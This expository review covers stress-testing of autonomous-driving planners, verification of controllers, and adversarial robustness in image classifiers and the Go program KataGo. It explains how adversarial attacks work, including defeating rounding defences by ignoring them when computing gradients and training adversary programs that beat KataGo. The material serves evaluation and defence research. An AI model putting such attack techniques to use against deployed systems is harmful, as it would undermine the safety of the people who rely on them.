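Baidu Apollo is open-source software designed to drive a vehicle without human supervision under specified conditions. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo's planner, the part that chooses a path through the traffic that the sensors have detected. They extracted 80 possible transitions between situations from the planner's code, such as from following a lane to stopping at a stop sign. They tested 30 of these, partly because the simulator's maps lacked the information needed for many of the others. They combined the 30 transitions with different behaviours of one nearby vehicle to create 712 starting scenarios, which a genetic algorithm expanded into 20,635 tests.

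The system failed in 520 of the tests, or 2.5%, and Kim and colleagues traced these failures by hand to 15 causes. At most 113 of the failures were collisions. In the rest, the car stopped and never moved again, missed its destination, or failed to carry out an emergency stop or pull over. The 2.5% isn't a failure rate for real traffic, because the search favoured difficult scenarios and nobody weighted the results to correct for this.

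In one collision, the planner reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead. Braking at the car's limit of 6 m/s² would have stopped it in about 6.5 metres, but the software that smooths the path for comfort prevented it from braking that hard. In another case, the planner did not change lanes because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart, above its limit of 3.8. It didn't alert the driver, and the car never reached its destination. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, which eliminated those failures with no apparent side effects.

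In a nine-hour comparison, the full method found ten distinct faults, while random testing found four, all in the first three hours. Removing either the scenario design or the genetic algorithm reduced the full method's total to seven. The paper describes one run for each method, and random searches vary from run to run, so the difference between ten and seven may be partly luck.

The search might also do better with a different score. The score used by Kim and colleagues combines the average distance to the other vehicle with the car's average sideways distance and angle from its lane. If the other vehicle stays 20 metres away for 59 seconds and comes within one metre for one second, the average distance is 19.7 metres. A harmless drive at a constant 15 metres has a lower average, so by average distance it looks more dangerous. Using the smallest distance instead would rank the two runs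 correctly.

All 15 causes were missing functions or faults in the planner's settings, path optimisation or design, so we can learn little about neural networks from the study. A genetic algorithm could search for a neural planner's failures in the same way, but Kim and colleagues got their list of transitions by reading the code, and a network's weights contain no such list.

### Whether the scenarios transfer to another driver

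A search looks for scenarios that expose weaknesses in the system it runs on, so the scenarios it finds may be harmless to another system. Yang and colleagues note that this is why libraries of test scenarios built with a stand-in for the real system often transfer poorly.

In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with their own generator, SCENGE. SCENGE starts with a short description of ordinary traffic. A language model uses traffic rules, driving-test questions and common crash types to add one dangerous road user, and writes the scenario as code for the simulator CARLA. SCENGE then records ten background vehicles, picks the four that most influence the situation, and adjusts their paths to crowd the car being tested and block its view.

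Three driving models trained by reinforcement learning crashed in an average of 82.0% of SCENGE's scenarios. The best rival generator caused crashes in 75.1%, and four others in 40% to 49%. SCENGE's headline gain of 31.96 percentage points is over the average of all five rivals; its lead over the best one is 6.9 points. Adding more hostile traffic didn't always raise the crash rate. It fell to 78.1% with six adjusted vehicles instead of four, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the chaos made the car drive more cautiously.

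They then tried the scenarios on LMDrive, a driving system built on a large language model that follows written instructions and uses cameras and LiDAR. Its driving score combines how much of the route it completes with the infractions it commits:

| Setting | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| No other traffic | 87.7 ± 2.4 | 92.2% |
| One dangerous road user | 83.7 ± 4.7 | 92.9% |
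| Full scenario with adjusted traffic | 80.4 ± 5.5 | 89.9% |

This is weak evidence of transfer. The score fell by 7.3 points, but the ranges for the first and last settings overlap. The first setting also had no other traffic, so adding other road users may account for part of the fall. Separating that effect from transfer would have required a run with the same number of vehicles driving normally.

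Timing could be part of the reason if a scenario transfers poorly from one driving system to another. SCENGE's background vehicles follow fixed scripts in the final test. Suppose a van blocks the view of a crossing for one second, six seconds into the run. A car driving at 10 m/s has covered 60 metres by then, while one driving 10% slower has covered only 54 and may reach the crossing after the van has gone.

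### Failures that no road would produce

A search can easily find collisions that no driver could avoid. For example, a pedestrian may step out 6 metres ahead of a car that needs 10 metres to stop and has no room to swerve. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Engineers can apply the same condition to a search by discarding every scenario in which a model of a competent driver would also crash.

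Simulated traffic can also behave unrealistically. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that popular simulators, including CARLA, usually control other vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded journeys, neither of which reproduces how drivers respond to each other. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, a replayed vehicle may drive into the back of it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simple rules can instead hide failures, because a simulated driver who always keeps a safe distance will never reveal that a car copes badly with tailgating.

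Liu and colleagues used several methods to keep their scenarios realistic, including penalising abrupt changes in the vehicles' motion and asking 30 licensed drivers to rate 40 videos. The average rating was 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. The drivers found the scenarios believable, but their ratings do not measure how often such scenarios happen, since a rare coincidence can also look natural on video.

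They also recreated two scenarios on a closed road with a real automated vehicle, running each 15 times at reduced difficulty. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from hiding in 11 of the 15 pedestrian runs. In 9 of the 15 scooter runs, it didn't change course for a scooter that sped up as the vehicle turned left. Simulator errors can't explain these failures. But 15 runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 92% for the pedestrian test, and two scenarios chosen by hand don't show what share of the simulated failures would also happen on a road.

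Some faults come from the simulator's data. Apollo's refusal to change lanes depended on a map with lanes 3.5 metres wide whose centres were 3.88 metres apart. Engineers would have to check whether the maps used on real roads contain similar mismatches, but the planner should report a refused lane change either way. For systems that drive by camera, the results also depend on how closely simulated images resemble real ones, as in the runway studies.

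Kim and colleagues took the positions and manoeuvres of the nearby vehicle in their simulations from ISO 34502, an international standard for evaluating safety with scenarios. They also drew on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. But researchers' use of a standard doesn't show that regulators accept the results of a search as evidence of safety. Work with manufacturers to test their driving systems with SCENGE is still only planned.

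### Ruling out whole groups of scenarios

A search becomes more exhaustive if it can skip scenarios that are provably safe. When the pedestrian is 20 to 30 metres away and the car travels at 5 to 10 m/s, the smallest margin is 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 metres, so the search can skip all of these cases. At the same distances but speeds of 10 to 15 m/s, the margin ranges from −10 to 15 metres, so those cases still need to be searched.

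RampoNN does this for control programs with several branches. The engine controller has four and selects one based on whether the speed is above 80 mph and whether the engine is above 3,300 revolutions per minute. Over ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ sequences of branches, or about a million. RampoNN arranges them in a tree and uses reachability analysis, like that for flight controllers, to bound the safety margin for all sequences with the same first steps. If the lower bound is positive, it discards the group. Otherwise it adds another step. Finally, an existing falsification tool, S-TaLiRo, searches the sequences that remain.

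The neural networks in this method represent the engine and the safety requirement, while the controller is ordinary code. The networks use polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU because polynomials gave tighter bounds. For the largest engine network, the computed set had about 20 times the volume of the outputs found by sampling. (The paper's text gives the difference as 19%, but its results table gives 1,901%.) For a ReLU network of similar size, the computed set had about 18,700 times the volume, which is far too loose to rule anything out.

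Tsujio and colleagues limited each run to three hours and found more violations with RampoNN than with any of the three alternatives. Only RampoNN found the engine violations that took ten steps to develop. In another experiment, it found a fault in a simple engine controller in 40 seconds. The developer added a safety mode for high speeds, and RampoNN found a new fault in the switch to that mode after about another minute of analysis. After a second correction, it ran for 17 minutes and found no more faults.

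It is unclear whether that last result is a proof. Tsujio and colleagues say that RampoNN classified every group as safe, but also that S-TaLiRo searched a few uncertain sequences without finding a violation, which does not prove those sequences safe. The proofs for the other groups also depend on an assumed limit on how much the neural model differs from the real engine.

Alternatively, engineers can simplify the system until a solver can check every scenario in a family. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues do this for a drone that flies between two points on a three-dimensional grid. Its fixed rules are to head for its destination, climb when an obstacle blocks its way and move sideways around no-fly zones. Each environment contains one to four box-shaped obstacles and one to four no-fly zones, whose positions and sizes vary within stated limits.

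Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, then searches for a permitted environment in which the drone breaks a rule, runs out of battery or fails to land at its destination within a fixed number of steps. If it finds one, it returns the environment and the flight as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the drone succeeds in every environment in the family. The ranges listed for the easier environments allow about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways to place two obstacles and two no-fly zones, so a single query can cover far more cases than anyone could simulate.

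However, the successful case that Ul Ain and colleagues explain in detail is very easy. Every obstacle and no-fly zone lies at a y-coordinate of at least 38, while the drone never goes beyond 28, so the drone could not reach any of them. As the grid grew, the solver completed fewer queries within the four hours allowed for each grid size.

The proof also applies only to a simplified mission. The model has no speed, wind or moving obstacles, and it checks the drone's position only at the end of each step, so it can miss a collision during a step. This could matter in the detailed example, which puts the drone at y = 0, 4, 16 and 28, although the stated rules allow moves of only one cell at a time. The model contains no neural network, so the proof doesn't cover a drone whose camera network gives the wrong position for an obstacle.

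## Adversarially trained classifiers and Go programs: does robustness extend to untested inputs and attacks?

When engineers find a failure by searching, they often repair the system by training it on similar failures, as in adversarial training of image classifiers. The network may then withstand the same attack on its training images. Before relying on it, engineers also need to know whether it stays robust on new images from the same source, against attacks not used in training, and under natural changes such as fog.

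### Robust risk and the need for more data

A network's ordinary risk is its average loss on new examples. Robust risk replaces the loss at each input x with the worst loss in the perturbation ball around it:

robust risk = E[ max loss(N(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

Here y is the correct label and E is the average over new examples. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, robust risk is the probability that a new example is misclassified somewhere in its ball. Adversarial training minimises the same worst-case loss averaged over the training examples, and robust generalisation concerns the difference between the two averages. In practice, projected gradient descent only approximates the exact maximum, so the measured values are lower bounds.

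A classifier can be much less robust on new images than on the ones it was trained on. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified almost all the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of the attacked test images. It still classified about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness.

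To find out whether a better training method could fix this, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple model of the data. Each example is a list of d numbers with a label of +1 or −1. The average example is θ in one class and −θ in the other, and each number has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose every entry of θ is 1, σ is 10, and d is 160,000, the number of pixels in a 400 × 400 grey image.

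A learner that has seen one example from class +1 can use that example's numbers as weights. It classifies a new image by multiplying each number by its weight and averaging the products. Each weight is mostly noise, but averaging 160,000 products nearly cancels the noise. A new image from class +1 scores about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the learner almost never makes a mistake.

An attacker who can change every number by 0.25 stops the noise from cancelling by moving each number against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.25 times the average size of the weights. The average size is about 8, so the score drops from 1 to −1 and the classifier fails on nearly every image. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the weights contain less noise and their average size falls to about 2.6. The attack then lowers the score by only 0.66, so the score stays positive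 and the classifier still works.

In this model σ grows as the fourth root of d. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy for any d, but for larger attacks the number needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that every learning algorithm has a robust error close to 50% if it has fewer than ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant factor.

The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the data, though. In the paper's second model, every number in an input is either +1 or −1. A classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each number to the nearer of the two values, so one training example is again enough. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which may be why networks had reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST by 2018.

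The extra examples don't all need labels. A network's robust error is at most its ordinary error plus the chance that its answer changes somewhere in the ball, and measuring that chance requires no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, used a similar split to show that, with enough unlabelled data, robust generalisation can be almost as easy as ordinary generalisation. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for the same two kinds of model that more data can widen the difference between the test errors of robust and ordinary models before narrowing it.

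### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get much worse, when engineers train them for longer. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks behave differently. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four data sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals):

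| Data | Largest change per value | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping early avoids most of the damage. It also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, then one of the best training methods, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues matched this with the original method by stopping it at the right moment. They chose that moment using the test set, so their lowest errors are slightly optimistic. Of the other remedies they tried, only extra unlabelled data did better than stopping early, and only sometimes.

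Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, later proved that infinitely many networks can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still have low robust test error, if the data are clean enough and the classes far enough apart for the size of the attack. The proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that ordinary training will find one. They also conclude that some robust generalisation gap is inevitable.

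A proof for each test image gives firmer evidence about new images than an attack does. The certified CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 35.49% at 8/255 on 10,000 test images. If those images are independent draws and played no part in training or choosing the network, then with 95% confidence it is correct and robust on at least 34.7% of new images from the same source. Rice and colleagues' best network classified 56.8% of attacked images correctly against one particular attack, ten-step projected gradient descent. A stronger attack might reduce that figure by an amount that can't be predicted with a sampling formula.

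### How stronger attacks broke published defences

Many defences looked effective only because the attacks used to test them were weak. Rice and colleagues list several that later attacks defeated, including defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, and detectors of adversarial images. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that a large group of defences relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made it hard to compute which changes to an image would fool the network, but such changes still existed.

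Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point, and the network appears perfectly robust. But changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 moves its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so the rounding magnifies the change fivefold. An attacker who knows about the defence can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, use it to alter the image, and test the result on the real system.

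An adaptive attack is one designed or trained against a particular defence. Rounding gave real protection in Schmidt and colleagues' second model because all the values were far from the threshold. When many values lie close to a threshold, rounding mainly hides the weakness from standard attacks. A non-adaptive attack can fail in both cases, so we can't tell from its failure whether rounding protects the model or mainly hides its weakness.

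### A Go program that loses to weak players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Robustness seems easier to achieve in Go than in image classification, because programs learn by playing against themselves and so face an opponent throughout training. They also play far better than any person. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when researchers attacked it, combines a neural network with a search of future moves. Its strength depends largely on how many positions, called visits, it examines per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

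Researchers trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

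Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a different exploit. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits and 97.3% against the unpatched one. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

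The adversary loses to amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Five defences and the adversaries that followed

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After more training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

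Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against every version. In the table, the result for May 2023 comes from Wang and colleagues, and the 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by Tseng's team:

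| Defended program | New adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| More of the same, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | The same adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Further positions added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
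| | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

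The other attacks in the table all use rings that differ in size and in the stones inside, differences a human player can handle easily. The defended networks seem to have learned particular versions of the ring but not the general pattern. The vision transformer's failure also counts against the theory that convolutional networks cause the weakness by judging the board too locally. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

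These defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary beat the nine-round network easily at 512 visits but hardly ever at 4,096, where the original attack had won 97.3% of games against the undefended program. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as the defence did. They suggest that a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

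*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this design reduced the attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the adversary in those games had trained against KataGo. Earlier defences had also done well against old adversaries, so the comparison doesn't show how well the new network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

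### What a list of failed attacks can establish

Testing a system against attacks gives only an upper bound on its robustness. If a classifier withstands three attacks on 60% of its test images, its true robust accuracy on the test set is at most 60%, and a fourth attack could lower that figure but not raise it.

The 3/n bound for random driving tests assumes that future tests come from the same distribution as past ones, so it doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses whichever attack works. The nine-round KataGo network beat all eight adversaries from earlier rounds after training on their games, but a new adversary then won 81% of the time at 512 visits. Even if the eight had been independent random draws kept out of the network's training, their failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the next draw had less than a 31% chance of success.

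Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by the computation needed to train a winning adversary, which lets them compare defences that all eventually fail. This measure is one-sided too, because the known attack that took the least computation gives only an upper limit on the minimum needed. Training the new ring attack took less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round network.

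### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without trying any attack. It builds a new classifier from an existing network by adding Gaussian noise to the image many times and choosing the label that the network gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label has probability at least p, where p is above one half, the smoothed label can't change within a distance of

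R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Distance means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The formula comes from the worst-case network for an attack that moves the image in one direction. Among networks that classify 90% of the noisy copies correctly, the one that loses its majority soonest has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. This boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image, and the attacker has to move the image that whole distance to reduce the correct share to half. Every other network with the same 90% keeps its majority for at least that distance, so the guarantee covers attacks nobody has invented yet and doesn't depend on the network's internal workings.

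Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it by sampling, commonly at a 99.9% confidence level. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.9 at that level, which gives the radius of 0.64. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample makes p look too high, so if an engineer certifies 10,000 images this way, up to ten of the certificates could be wrong on average.

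Certifying a larger radius takes many more runs of the network. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.23 if all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, and 1.9 if all of 100,000 agree. Certifying every frame from a camera that delivers 30 frames per second, with 10,000 copies per frame, would take 300,000 runs per second. More noise also increases the radius for a given p, but it lowers p by making the image harder to recognise. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.5 hides a lot of detail.

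Still, smoothing worked on much larger images than other certified methods could handle at the time. Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 49% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a certificate that no change of length less than 0.5 would alter the label. An attacker could use a change of about that length to move one value by half its range, or spread it evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, moving each by only a third of one brightness step.

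The certificate therefore covers a different set of changes from the usual per-pixel limit. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value on a CIFAR-10 image would require a radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 requires a top-class probability of 99.97%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes newer versions that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

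An engineer can use smoothing to certify each new image as it arrives, without knowing its correct label. But the certificate shows only that the predicted label is stable. If the smoothed classifier confidently labels a lorry as a car, smoothing can still certify that label.

### Natural change

A mild natural change can far exceed what these methods cover. Dimming a photograph by 20% lowers a pixel of brightness 0.8 by 0.16, or about 41 brightness steps, five times the usual limit of 8. On a CIFAR-10 image of medium brightness, the total change has a length of about 5.5, compared with a certified radius of 0.64. The network may well recognise the darker photograph, but neither kind of certificate guarantees that it will.

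A change in the inputs can cause errors without being aimed at a particular network. Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robustness can need more data uses a single fixed shift for each class, chosen without looking at the classifier. In their model, a systematic change in the data could therefore defeat any classifier trained on too few examples. But that shift is the worst one for the model, and a real change in the weather may be much less harmful than its size suggests.

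Ordinary use also may not reveal weaknesses that an attacker would find. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo or analysed games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of its two weaknesses before their adversaries did. Those years of play were good evidence of how KataGo performs against ordinary opponents, who rarely try to build a ring of stones because doing so is normally bad play. Similarly, several winters of successful use show that a camera network can handle the snow in those winters, but they don't show that it can handle a sticker designed to fool it.
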